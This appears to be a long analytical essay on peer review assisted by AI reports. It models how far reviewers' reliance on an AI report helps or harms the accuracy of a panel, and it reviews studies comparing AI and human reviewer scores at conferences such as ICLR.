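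Spiro's figure probably overstates how much the models share misjudgments. A forecaster who gives an event a well-founded 70% chance still has an error of 0.3 if it happens and 0.7 if it doesn't, and a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. If the correlation were 0.39, as Kohli found among nine models, the reduction would be about 40%. Using different models would then help noticeably, but much less than using independent ones.

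### The best weight and the break-even weight

As w rises from 0, the panel's error variance falls, reaches a minimum and then rises again. Bhargava and colleagues show that the minimum lies at

w = B / (A + B)

where the variance is AB/(A + B). Their online appendix gives a general condition for an AI-assisted panel to beat an unaided one. In the simple case where the AI report doesn't change how accurate the reviewers' own estimates are, the break-even weight follows from setting the two variances equal:

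w²A + (1 − w)²B = B

Expanding the square, cancelling B and dividing by w leaves w(A + B) = 2B, so the break-even weight is

w = 2B / (A + B)

This is exactly twice the best weight. Substituting it into the formula for induced correlation gives the correlation at the break-even point:

4AB / [4AB + m(A − B)²]

The next table applies these formulas to panels of independent reviewers. Its last column gives V/(A + V), the weight that would make one reviewer's own score most accurate.

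| Human reviewers | AI's error variance, relative to one reviewer's | Best weight for the panel | Break-even weight | Induced correlation at break-even | Best weight for one reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
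| 5 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The induced correlation that a panel can tolerate ranges from 0.16 to 0.89, so a journal could not judge its AI policy by the correlation between reports alone. With three reviewers, an induced correlation of 0.3 would be harmless if the AI had the same variance as one reviewer, but harmful if it had twice that variance.

Larger panels can give the AI less weight before they become less accurate than an unaided panel, just as they had lower break-even correlations. If A is smaller than B, so that the AI is more accurate than the whole unaided panel, the break-even weight exceeds 1. Reliance then never hurts in this model, and even reviewers who copied the AI would be more accurate than the unaided panel. The best weight is still below 1, because the reviewers' own estimates contain information that the AI lacks. To be more accurate than a panel of three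 independent reviewers, an AI would need less than a third of one reviewer's error variance.

A more accurate AI does not always make a panel more accurate. Suppose three reviewers give a weight of 0.2 to an AI with twice their error variance. The panel's variance is 0.293, compared with 0.333 without the AI. The journal then switches to an AI with half the error variance of the first, and the reviewers, impressed by it, raise their weight to 0.5. The panel's variance goes back up to 0.333. In Bhargava and colleagues' model, a more accurate AI likewise reduces error directly but may also lead reviewers to rely on it more.

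### Sensible reliance by each reviewer can be too much for the panel

Even careful, skeptical reviewers can go past the panel's break-even point. When A = V, a reviewer who wants to submit the most accurate score should give the AI a weight of 0.5. If all three reviewers do this, the panel is exactly at its break-even point.

With a noisier AI, reviewers give it more than the break-even weight. If the AI's error variance is 2, a reviewer's score is most accurate when it gives the AI a weight of one third. Each reviewer's error variance then falls from 1 to 0.67, but the error variance of the editor's average across three reviewers rises from 0.333 to 0.370. With three reviewers, the average gets worse in this way whenever the AI is noisier than a single reviewer. With five, it gets worse whenever the AI has more than a third of a reviewer's error variance. This cannot happen with two reviewers,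 because the most accurate weight for one report is always below the break-even weight for a pair.

The same conflict arises in forecasting. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains that any weight on a forecaster's prediction applies to both the private and the shared information in it, so a weighted average always gives too much weight to some information or too little to the rest. Rilling (2024) notes in *Neutral Pivoting* that shared information can bias the simple average of even a large, skilled panel.

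A reviewer who wants to give the best overall verdict will reasonably use everything available, including the AI report. But the editor already has that report and learns more from reviewers' own opinions of the paper, so the journal should ask for those. Scoring reviewers on their individual accuracy would discourage independent opinions, because it would reward reviewers for moving towards the AI's verdict.

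### Two assisted reviewers against three unaided ones

Bhargava and colleagues also use their model to ask whether an AI report could replace a human reviewer. In their example, reviewers become more accurate as they spend longer on a paper, but with diminishing returns. Three unaided reviewers each spend 1.204 units of time and have an error variance of 1.43, so their average has a variance of 0.476. If the journal drops one reviewer and divides the same total time between the other two, each spends 1.806 units and has a variance of 1.20. Without an AI, the variance of their average would be 0.598. The extra time does not fully make up for the lost reviewer, so the AI report would have to reduce the variance from 0.598 to 0.476.

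Bhargava and colleagues set the reliance weight at 0.2 and work through four scenarios. The last column below, derived from their formula, gives the weights at which the two assisted reviewers are more accurate than the three unaided ones.

| Scenario | AI's error variance | Panel's error variance at w = 0.2 | Range of w with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reviewers work no faster | 2.00 | 0.463 | 0.15 to 0.31 |
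| 2. More accurate AI | 1.33 | 0.436 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| 3. AI makes reviewers' time 28% more productive | 1.54 | 0.417 | 0.08 to 0.45 |
| 4. As 3, with 10% less reviewer time | 1.54 | 0.427 | 0.10 to 0.44 |

In the first scenario, the AI can make the panel slightly more accurate even though it is noisier than any human reviewer. At the best weight, 0.23, the variance is 0.461, about 3% below that of the unaided panel. The AI helps only at weights between 0.15 and 0.31. Below that range, the reviewers take too little from the AI to make up for the missing reviewer, and above it, the AI's errors outweigh its benefit. A journal that planned for a weight of 0.2 but got 0.35 would have one fewer reviewer and a less accurate panel.

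Bhargava and colleagues attribute the gain partly to having fewer reviewers, which gives each one more time. Their formula does not support this explanation. If the journal kept all three reviewers, with the same total time as before, and showed them the AI report from the first scenario, the variance at a weight of 0.2 would be 0.385, a much larger improvement than the two-reviewer panel achieves. The gain comes from the AI's information, and dropping a reviewer loses most of it.

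This result depends on Bhargava and colleagues' assumption that each hour a reviewer spends on a paper adds less than the one before, though they mention that the real relation may be S-shaped. A reviewer may need several hours to understand a difficult paper before noticing anything useful, in which case two thorough reviewers could be better than three hurried ones. Some journals also cannot find a third reviewer, and the example does show that a fairly noisy AI could make up for the shortage if reliance on it stays within a limited range.

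### Time saved is a separate benefit

A journal can use the gain to reduce reviewing time instead of improving accuracy. With three reviewers, the AI from the first scenario and a weight of 0.2, each reviewer could spend about 36% less time on a paper and the panel would still match the unaided variance of 0.476. With two reviewers, total time would fall by about 9%. Neither figure assumes that the AI report makes reviewing faster, so the savings would be larger if it spared reviewers routine checks.

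Small savings in reviewer time matter most when a journal is near capacity. In Bhargava and colleagues' model, the expected response time is proportional to 1/(capacity − submissions). Suppose a journal can handle 100 papers a month and receives 90. If each paper takes 10% less reviewer time, capacity rises to 111 and the expected response time falls by more than half. *Management Science* received 5,735 submissions in 2025, 22% more than the year before.

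The two published commentaries disagree about how urgent this is. Terwiesch (2026), in *Don't Build a Better Fax Machine*, accepts that congestion is a problem and suggests that journals might publish every submission and let the scientific community judge it afterwards. *The Sound We Haven't Heard Before* doubts that rising submissions threaten a journal like *Management Science* so severely, and proposes judging any AI tool by whether it requires more of human judgment or less. Neither commentary tests the assumption that the AI's errors are independent of the reviewers'.

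Relying on the AI report still saves time after reliance passes the break-even weight. A journal with a long backlog might knowingly accept a slightly less accurate panel in return for much faster decisions. It should count the two effects separately, because delays are easier to see than lost accuracy. The model includes only reviewers' hours, not the editor's time or the wait for the authors' reply, which could cancel some of the gain in speed.

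### When the AI already shares the reviewers' errors

The model assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the reviewers' own. If they have covariance C, the previous section's formula for an editor's weighted average gives the panel's error variance, with w in place of x. The break-even weight becomes

w = 2(B − C) / (A + B − 2C)

The best weight is again half the break-even weight. With three reviewers and A = V = 1, an error correlation of 0.15 between the AI and each reviewer gives C = 0.15. If the reviewers' errors are still independent of one another, the break-even weight falls from 0.50 to 0.35, the best weight falls to 0.18, and the largest possible reduction in variance falls from 0.083 to 0.033.

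Such a case is possible but rather special, because the AI has to share a different habit with each reviewer. One reviewer might overrate large samples and another fashionable topics, while the AI overrates both. If the AI and all three reviewers instead share one habit, and it accounts for 0.15 of each one's error variance, the reviewers' errors also correlate with each other. B then rises from 0.333 to 0.433, but the break-even weight stays at 0.50 because the common error enters the panel's average in full at any weight. Only the private errors determine the break-even weight, and they behave as in the original model. The AI is still less useful than it is when all errors are independent, since at the best weight it reduces the panel's variance by 16% rather than 25%.

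The break-even weight falls when the AI has the reviewers' bias in a stronger form. In the earlier example of three reviewers with a two-point language penalty and an AI whose private errors are as large as theirs, the AI's own penalty determines how much reliance the panel can tolerate:

| AI's language penalty | Break-even weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.74 |
| 2 points, as for the reviewers | 0.50 |
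| 3 points | 0.30 |
| 4 points | 0.11 |

Spiro offers some evidence that AI models and people share biases before either influences the other. Across five subject areas, such as technology and health, the average errors of the three AI models had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters on questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch. Spiro concludes that the models probably inherited human biases from their training data. A correlation across five categories is weak evidence, and forecasting differs from reviewing, but the result gives little support to the assumption that AI and human errors are independent.

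Bhargava and colleagues state that their model also excludes errors in a consistent direction. Any such error in the AI report enters every reviewer's score, multiplied by w. If the AI overrates papers with polished prose by one point, those papers gain w points on average relative to other papers.

### When reliance and effort vary

A single weight for all papers is another simplification. Reviewers may be able to tell when an AI report is poor and ignore it. Suppose the AI's error variance is 0.2 on half of the papers and 1.8 on the other half, so that its average is still 1. Three reviewers with an error variance of 1 and an average reliance weight of 0.5 could then produce quite different results:

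- If they use 0.5 on every paper, the panel's error variance is 0.333, the same as without the AI.
- If they use 0.7 where the AI is reliable and 0.3 where it is not, the variance falls to 0.227.
- If they do the reverse, it rises to 0.547.

Reviewers may rely most on the AI when a paper lies outside their expertise, and an unusual paper may also be one that the AI judges badly. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people's ability to tell good advice from bad in yes-or-no decisions. When the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, they can do well by accepting most of its advice, even if they are poor at spotting its mistakes. The result reverses when the people are more accurate than the AI.

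Differences between reviewers matter less than differences between papers. If one reviewer ignores the AI report, another gives it a weight of 0.25 and a third gives it 0.5, the panel's variance is 0.264, compared with 0.250 if all three give it 0.25.

Reading the AI report may also change how reviewers examine the paper. They might skip a section that the AI has covered, which would make their own estimates noisier. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* raises the possibility that reviewers who see the same assessment will investigate related parts of the manuscript. Their own estimates would then be correlated even before they gave the AI any weight. With three reviewers and A = 1, even if the reviewers give the AI the best weight of 0.25, the gain from the AI disappears if the variance of their own errors rises by 44%, or if the correlation between those errors reaches 0.22. Larger increases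 would make the reviewers' combined judgment less accurate than it would have been without the AI.

### Correcting for reliance afterwards

When the journal supplies the AI report, the editor has the advantage of knowing what the AI wrote, which is not true when reviewers privately consult their own tools. An editor who also knew the reliance weight, w, could calculate the average of the reviewers' own estimates. If the AI gave a paper 9, the reviewers' final scores average 7 and w is 0.5, their own estimates must have averaged 5. The editor could then combine the 5 and the 9 using the best weight for the AI's score, which is 0.25 when A = V and there are three reviewers, to get 6.

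Chen, Fine and Huberman (2002), in *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, tested a correction for shared information in the laboratory. Groups of nine to eleven students predicted which of ten outcomes was the true one, using some private evidence and some that several participants had seen. A formula that treated their predictions as independent counted the shared evidence more than once. Chen and colleagues therefore also paid participants to report what they thought everyone knew, and removed that information before combining the predictions. The corrected forecast was more accurate than both an information market and the best individual participant. A journal would not need to ask its reviewers what they all knew from the AI report, because it already has the report.

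The editor would need a good estimate of w to make this correction. If the editor assumes a weight of 0.5 and the true weight is 0.3, the correction subtracts too much and raises the error variance from 0.253 to 0.370, which is worse than having no AI at all. Assuming 0.3 when the true weight is 0.5 lowers the error variance slightly, from 0.333 to 0.311. An editor who is unsure how far the reviewers followed the AI should therefore correct for less reliance than they suspect.

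## Who should see the AI report, and when

Editors cannot easily tell afterwards how far reviewers followed an AI report, but a journal can decide in advance who sees it and when. It can keep the report with the editor, send it to every reviewer at the start, release it after reviewers submit a first score, or give it to only one reviewer. It can also limit the AI to a fixed list of checks, so that the report contains no overall verdict for reviewers to follow.

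The table gives the panel's error variance for three reviewers when A = V = 1 and all errors are independent. The reliance weight w applies only to reviewers who read the report. A "fourth vote" means the editor gives the AI's score a quarter of the total weight.

| Who reads the AI report | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Editor only, as a fourth vote | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
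| One reviewer | 0.292 | 0.278 | 0.292 |
| Two reviewers | 0.264 | 0.278 | 0.375 |
| All three reviewers | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.583 |
| All three reviewers, and the editor as a fourth vote | 0.297 | 0.438 | 0.672 |

Keeping the report with the editor is at least as accurate as any other option in every column, because the reviewers' habits no longer matter. It causes no delay, because the AI can run while the reviewers work. But reviewers still have to do routine checks that the AI also does, and they cannot warn the editor when the AI has misread a proof.

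Sending the report to everyone first could save more work, but only if reviewers trust it enough to skip what it covers. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* cites a study in which ChatGPT helped reviewers to summarise papers and phrase their judgments but did not shorten reviewing, because they had to verify its output. *Fighting Fire with Fire* mentions the risk that, if the AI regularly flags missing robustness checks, reviewers will start to demand more of them and reject publishable papers. Every reviewer would then become stricter in the same way, so averaging their judgments would not correct the error.

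### Counting the same report twice

Of the options that use the AI report, the one in the last row of the table is the least accurate in every column, because the AI's score enters twice. If the editor gives the AI a weight of *v* and the reviewers' average the remaining 1 − v, and the reviewers have already relied on the AI at weight w, its total weight is

v + (1 − v)w

Suppose w is 0.4 and the editor adds the AI as a fourth vote, so that v is 0.25. The AI's total weight is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55, and the error variance is 0.370. That is worse than the 0.333 of a panel without AI, and much worse than the 0.280 from averaging only the three human scores. Under the earlier assumptions, counting the AI a second time raises the share of wrong decisions from 20.4% to 22.6%, compared with 21.8% without AI. This happens without anyone being careless, since each reviewer's score still comes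 mostly from their own reading and the editor has given the AI the same weight as each human reviewer.

When w is 0.4, any v above one sixth makes the panel less accurate than it would be without AI. The best v is −0.25. It is negative because the reviewers' average already contains too much of the AI's score, so the editor should subtract some of it.

This subtraction works only if w is stable across papers. Suppose reviewers use a weight of 0.2 on half the papers and 0.6 on the other half, and the editor corrects every paper for the average of 0.4. The correction removes all of the AI's information from the first half and leaves too much in the second. The average error variance is 0.333 with the correction, without it, and with no AI at all. If w had been 0.4 on every paper, the same correction would have lowered the variance from 0.280 to 0.250.

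Subtraction also cannot restore work that reviewers skipped because the AI had covered it. If skipping that work raises the variance of the reviewers' own errors by half, even an editor who knew w exactly and used ideal weights would only match the accuracy of a panel without AI.

### Asking for a score before releasing the report

A journal can avoid estimating w by recording each reviewer's judgment before they see the AI's. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a framework for modelling organisations of people and AI agents, notes that recording a person's judgment first can preserve information that would otherwise be lost, but showing them the advice early can supply knowledge they lack. Which matters more depends on how capable the person and the AI are, how much their errors overlap, how much the person relies on the advice and how their judgments are combined.

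*Recursive Organization Improvement* also warns that an apparent gain from showing people advice may come only from reweighting evidence they already had. In peer review, if reviewers merely move their first scores towards the AI's, the editor could have calculated the same average without asking anyone to revise. The second round is useful when reviewers do something a formula cannot, such as showing that one of the AI's objections is false or admitting that it found a flaw they had missed. It therefore makes sense to keep both scores and ask for a reason whenever a score changes.

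Reviewers who see the AI report only after writing their own have to return to the paper, and some will not. When ICLR offered AI feedback on submitted reviews in 2025, reviewers revised about a quarter of them, according to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that most reviewers who answered a survey about the AAAI-26 trial said the AI reviews had not changed their evaluation, though a minority said they had.

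Asking reviewers for a score before they see the AI report protects that score from anchoring, but the report may still affect how they review the paper. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, a working paper by the economist Joshua Gans, points out that even a report delivered after the reviews can change what reviewers investigate if they know in advance which issues it will check. A reviewer who expects the AI to examine the statistics may not check them. A journal could withhold the list of checks from its reviewers, but it would then be less open about how it uses AI.

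### Giving the report to one reviewer

Gans's working paper is about how much information reaches the editor. A human review is valuable for what it adds to the AI report. Sharing the report with reviewers can improve every review and still leave the editor knowing less, because the reviewers may repeat its mistakes, investigate related parts of the manuscript and overlook the same problems. Gans concludes that giving the report to only one reviewer can be the best way to combine AI assistance with independent investigation, provided the report improves that reviewer's work during the investigation.

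That condition is essential. In the table above, giving the report to one reviewer is never as accurate as leaving it with the editor, because the table assumes that reading it does not help anyone examine the paper. Giving it to one reviewer has an advantage when the task is to find flaws and not just to produce a score. Suppose the AI has missed a decisive flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of ten parts of a manuscript. Two reviewers each have time to check four parts thoroughly. Reading the AI report saves a reviewer enough routine work to check a fifth.

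| Who reads the AI report | Chance that a reviewer checks the flawed part |
|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 64% |
| One reviewer | 70% |
| Both, and they choose parts independently | 75% |
| Both, and the report leads them to the same five parts | 50% |

Giving the report to both reviewers is best if it leads them to the same five parts on fewer than a fifth of papers. Above a fifth, giving it to one reviewer is better, and above 44%, even giving it to neither is better than giving it to both.

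Showing the AI report to only one reviewer also limits the damage from heavy reliance. If that reviewer copies the AI completely, the panel becomes two independent humans and one AI, and its error variance is 0.333, the same as without AI. Double counting also increases the error variance less. At w = 0.5, adding the AI as a fourth vote gives a variance of 0.281 if one reviewer reads the report, compared with 0.438 if all three do.

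In a note, Bhargava and colleagues consider the reverse arrangement, in which all reviewers but one receive the report. This lowers the induced correlation, but the reviewer without the report loses any help it gives. They leave that trade-off to future work. In either arrangement, the journal is unlikely to decide much faster, because reviewers work in parallel and the editor still waits for the slowest, who may not have the report.

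According to Gans, the best policy also depends on whether reviewers are willing and able to comply, what monitoring costs, and whether the journal can keep reviewers' identities confidential. Withholding the report from a reviewer achieves little if that reviewer can produce a similar one in a few minutes. Gans suggests that journals compare policies by randomly varying who receives the report and measuring how much reviewers disagree, which does not require knowing any paper's true quality.

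### Dividing the questions between AI and reviewers

A journal can also divide the questions between the AI and the reviewers. If the AI checks only whether the references exist and the reported statistics are consistent, its report gives reviewers no opinion of the paper's importance to follow. Bhargava and colleagues accept that a strict division could lower the correlation between AI and human judgments, but they consider it impractical because the questions are intertwined. For instance, a reviewer who cannot follow the writing will struggle to judge the contribution. They would let the AI concentrate on checks that the journal has tested and still allow reviewers to look at the same points.

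Dividing the work saves effort only if reviewers leave some checks to the AI, and the journal then has one opinion on those checks instead of several. If the AI wrongly approves the statistics, for example, no one else is checking them. Losing the other opinions is acceptable for checks that the AI does more reliably than people, or that reviewers rarely do.

AI tests for reproducibility, preregistration and similar signs of credibility can extend what reviewers are able to do. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) argues that using them to filter out bad science is counterproductive, because the theory connecting these signs to quality is contested or incomplete. Fake citations are a good reason to stop a paper, but their absence is little evidence that its conclusions are right. If editors start to reject papers that fail a check meant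 to help reviewers, every submission is exposed to the same mistake.

In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) ask which questions in peer review most need a human answer. They divided peer review into ten aspects and had three inexpensive AI models assess each aspect of up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR. They then tested how well the AI assessments, combined with human judgments on only some aspects, predicted a paper's average reviewer score.

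Under their linear model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is the variance left in the human judgment after predicting it from the AI's assessment, multiplied by the square of the coefficient that relates this remainder to the final score. A large gap between the AI and the reviewers does not by itself justify asking a person. If the AI always scores novelty two points higher than reviewers do, its assessment already predicts theirs. When people answered two questions, asking about the aspects on which the AI was expected to disagree with them most made predictions worse by 0.08 to 0.14 points.

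The method always chose the same three aspects: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. With GPT-5-mini's assessments alone, the average prediction error was about 0.70 on the ten-point scale. Adding human judgments on those three aspects reduced it to 0.475, compared with 0.481 for human judgments on all ten aspects without AI. The AI also made up for some of the noise in individual reviews. Its assessments combined with two judgments from one reviewer predicted the average score better than that reviewer's judgments on all ten aspects.

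These results come from finished reviews of whole papers, from which an AI model extracted the human judgments, so no reviewer was asked about only three aspects. Because the judgments came from the same reports as the scores being predicted, Tan and colleagues also used one reviewer's judgments to predict the other reviewers' scores. Human judgments on three aspects still closed 89% to 95% of the gap between using the AI alone and using it with human judgments on all ten. However, the method is still judged by how well it predicts reviewers' opinions, so reproducing a prejudice they all share would count as a correct prediction.

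Tan and colleagues don't claim that their method saves reviewers time, since a reviewer has to read the paper whether the journal asks three questions or ten. The method also never selected ethics as a question for human reviewers. At most 3.8% of the reviews discussed ethics, and Tan and colleagues recommend that journals always reserve such questions for people. When no person answers a question, the AI can repeat the same mistake across papers. As safeguards, they suggest having people fully review a random sample of papers and asking reviewers for their judgments before showing them the AI's reasoning.

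### Asking what a referee adds

In *What to do about AI referee reports*, Gans proposes a method that does not require controlling what reviewers read. The editor has a language model write a report on the paper. When each referee report arrives, the editor uses a language model to identify any comments or insights that go beyond the AI report, and considers these in the decision. Referees may use AI as they like, but the editor can see what they have contributed themselves.

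Gans's own experience as an author prompted the idea. Gans guesses that AI wrote all or much of about half the reviews Gans received that year. On one paper with five reports, a detector flagged three as wholly or partly AI-generated, including the most favourable. Gans also runs papers through AI models before submitting them, and finds that AI-written reviews tend to repeat objections Gans has already considered and dismissed as irrelevant. If many authors do this, a growing share of the criticisms that AI reports still raise will be ones the authors have good reason to ignore.

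The comparison would expose a referee who pastes in a chatbot's report. It is less useful for judging how far a referee relied on AI, because it compares comments and not verdicts. A referee could adopt the AI's recommendation and still appear to have contributed by adding two small original remarks. If another referee found a fatal error without help, and the AI found it too, the comparison would give that referee no credit, even though the independent finding is good evidence that the error is real. *Recursive Organization Improvement* shows more generally that a public record of two parties' judgments may not show whether one copied the other or they already shared the same errors. A record of their first judgments, and of when each party saw the other's, can show which happened. Gans's method would therefore be most informative at a journal that also withholds its AI report from referees.

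### A journal's own AI or reviewers' private tools

If reviewers already use AI in secret, hiding the journal's report does not make them independent. The editor also doesn't know how much they relied on AI or what their tools wrote. Using different prompts offers limited protection against shared errors. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows mathematically that when several AI agents run on the same underlying model, varying their prompts cannot remove the errors common to all of them. It also finds such errors in repeated runs of a real model.

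Undisclosed AI use also causes double counting that the editor cannot see. In the next table, some of the three reviewers privately consult an AI tool and give it a weight of 0.5. The editor then adds the journal's own AI report as a fourth vote. Each AI is as noisy as one reviewer. The errors of any two AIs correlate at either 0.77, as Spiro found for forecasts, or 0.39, as Kohli found for sentence classification.

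| Reviewers using private AI | Correlation 0.77: without journal's AI | Correlation 0.77: with it | Correlation 0.39: without journal's AI | Correlation 0.39: with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| One | 0.278 | 0.267 | 0.278 | 0.243 |
| Two | 0.265 | 0.308 | 0.244 | 0.248 |
| Three | 0.295 | 0.373 | 0.232 | 0.266 |

The journal's AI report still helps when one reviewer uses AI, but it makes the panel less accurate when two or three do. More than half of the researchers in the Frontiers survey had used AI for peer review, so a journal should not assume that the first row describes its own panels.

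Bhargava and colleagues argue that journals should provide an AI report openly. The journal then knows what the AI wrote and can run experiments to estimate how far reviewers follow it. Authors can see the report and correct its mistakes, which they cannot do with a reviewer's private chatbot. Manuscripts also stay out of public AI services that may retain them. Bhargava and colleagues expect reviewers to have less reason to consult their own tools if they have an official report, though they concede that some will still do so out of habit and convenience.

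The table shows a disadvantage of giving all reviewers the same official report. Three reviewers who rely on private tools at a weight of 0.5 have an error variance of 0.295 if the tools are very similar and 0.232 if they are less similar. If they relied on one official report to the same degree, the variance would be 0.333, because they would all receive the same errors. To break even, the official AI's error variance would have to be about 15% lower than that of the very similar tools, or 41% lower than that of the less similar ones. An editor who knew the reliance weight could correct for it and reduce the official panel's variance to 0.250, which beats private use only if the private tools are very similar. The openness of a governed system is therefore valuable only if the journal uses it to measure reliance and adjust for it.

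People may also rely more on an official report than on a chatbot. Bhargava and colleagues cite research in which people felt uncomfortable disagreeing with an algorithm that an institution had endorsed, and note that a journal's AI would have this kind of authority. They would not let the AI recommend acceptance or rejection, and would show the problems it flags first, with the evidence available on request. Authors who know which AI a journal uses could also tailor their papers to it. Bhargava and colleagues cite evidence that having a language model rewrite a paper can raise its AI review score through changes in style alone, and suggest that journals vary the prompts and criteria over time.

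Allowing reviewers to use AI privately would not reveal how they use it. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the rules at ICML, another machine-learning conference, objects that under the conference's permissive policy, authors cannot tell whether a reviewer used AI to polish sentences or to write the entire review.

Gans argues in a working paper that when some reviewers already use AI, sharing the journal's AI assessment with reviewers can improve peer review, provided it replaces some of their use of private AI tools that make similar errors. Even then, giving the assessment to one reviewer may be better than giving it to both or neither. A report limited to a few set checks would probably replace less private AI use than a full review would, since reviewers could still turn to a chatbot for everything else.

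The commentaries in *Management Science* support open governance but differ on what it should protect. *The Sound We Haven't Heard Before* argues that people should keep responsibility for judging novelty and contribution. It claims that a model tuned on what a journal has already rewarded cannot supply real novelty, and that scholars' boredom is a better detector of derivative work than any software. On this view, a journal has more reason to withhold the AI's opinion of a paper's novelty from reviewers than any other part of the AI report. But reviewers share the tendency to be bored by familiar work, so a panel may undervalue a careful replication, and adding more reviewers with the same taste would not help.

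Terwiesch welcomes clear norms for AI use but questions whether journals should rely on an editor and a few anonymous referees. If journals published every submission and left criticism to open debate, papers would no longer wait years for publication. AI agents could help readers find worthwhile papers, and an AI screen like the one Bhargava and colleagues propose could moderate content. But judgments still wouldn't be independent, because later commenters would read earlier comments before forming a view. And if many readers used the same agent to choose papers, its errors would determine which papers received any scrutiny.

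## How far AI and human reviewers agree on the same papers

Because a paper's true quality is unobserved, nobody can directly measure how strongly the errors of AI and human reviewers are correlated. Researchers have instead measured how often the two give the same papers similar scores, recommend the same decision or raise the same criticisms. This agreement limits how strong or weak the correlation can be but does not determine it.

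### Scores at a machine-learning conference

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had two AI models from late 2025 review 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions. Both models received the same instructions, adapted to the conference's reviewer guidelines. The human scores date from before the authors replied and the reviewers discussed the papers.

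| Pair of reviewers | Score correlation | Pairs of scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 | 60 |
| Two humans, same 60 papers | 0.14 | 359 |
| Two humans, whole conference | 0.18 | 112,180 |
| GPT-5.1 and a human | 0.26 | 238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a human | 0.12 | 238 |
| Either model and a human | 0.15 | 476 |

The two models agreed with each other far more than humans agreed with anyone. This might simply mean that the models are better judges, since reviewers who recognise quality will tend to agree. A short calculation tests that explanation. Suppose true quality is the only thing that any two reviewers' scores have in common. The correlation between their scores is then the product of each reviewer's correlation with true quality. Two equally good models that correlate at 0.49 must each correlate with quality at √0.49 = 0.70. Two humans who correlate at 0.14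 must each correlate with it at √0.14 = 0.37. The scores of an AI and a human should therefore correlate at

√(0.49 × 0.14) = 0.26

The observed correlation between AI and human reviewers is 0.15. Using the conference-wide human correlation of 0.18 raises the predicted value to 0.30, which widens the gap. The models therefore seem to share something that human reviewers do not, such as a preference for a certain style of paper. If human reviewers agree only because of paper quality, then quality accounts for just 0.15² / 0.14 = 0.16 of the 0.49 correlation between models.

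The pooled correlation of 0.15 is slightly too low for this purpose. GPT's average score was 7.3 and Claude's was 6.1, so pooling their scores adds variation unrelated to the papers. The average of the two separate correlations is 0.19. If GPT and Claude agreed only because both recognised quality, each model's correlation with humans would have to be about 0.26. GPT's was 0.26, but Claude's was 0.12, so recognising quality cannot be the only reason they agreed.

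Chance is a more serious alternative explanation for the gap. With only 60 papers, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the two models runs from about 0.27 to 0.66. If the true correlation were 0.27, the predicted correlation between AI and human scores would be 0.19, and there would be no gap to explain. A value that low is less likely because, as Baumann and colleagues note, an earlier study of AI reviewers at the Agents4Science conference found an average correlation of 0.48 between models. But the correlations between AI and human scores are also uncertain, because they come from the same 60 papers.

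### Why score correlation is not error correlation

The gap could also come from errors that human reviewers share. Part of the 0.14 correlation between their scores may reflect common tastes, such as a liking for fashionable topics. Human scores would then follow true quality less closely than the calculation assumes, so even an AI that judged quality perfectly would agree with them less.

Each row of the next table reproduces the same three score correlations: 0.49 between models, 0.14 between humans and 0.15 between a model and a human. The rows differ in how much of each score reflects true quality, but all assume that errors are unrelated to quality.

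| Assumption | Human score variance due to quality | AI score variance due to quality | Error correlation, two humans | Error correlation, two AIs | Error correlation, AI and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AIs share errors | 14% | 16% | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Only the humans share errors | 5% | 49% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the agreement involving humans is shared error | 7% | 8% | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
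| Scores do not reflect quality at all | 0% | 0% | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

Score correlations alone cannot show which of the first two rows is true, and the two would lead a journal to opposite policies. In the first row, an AI judges papers about as well as one human reviewer, and a second AI largely repeats the first one's mistakes. In the second row, the AIs judge papers much better than the humans do and should get most of the weight.

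These results are more informative about the overlap between AI and human errors. The values in the last column of the table never exceed 0.15, which is below the break-even correlation of 0.22 for an AI that joins three independent reviewers as an equally noisy fourth vote. For GPT-5.1 alone, the upper limit on the correlation is 0.26. But the correlation would only be that high if agreement between humans were also pure error, and in that case the humans' errors would have a correlation of 0.14, which raises the break-even point to 0.33. Shared error alone would therefore probably not make a single AI review harmful at ICLR.

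Low agreement with human reviewers is worthless if the AI disagrees because it cannot tell good papers from bad, and older models often could not. In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues had three inexpensive models score 400 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS from 2021 to 2024. Human scores differed significantly between accepted and rejected papers at all eight conferences, but the models' scores did so in only 9 of 24 tests. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of 300 ophthalmology manuscripts, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each recommended rejecting 2%. Recommendations that favour nearly every paper give an editor almost no information about which ones to publish, even if the AI's errors are independent of the human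 reviewers' errors.

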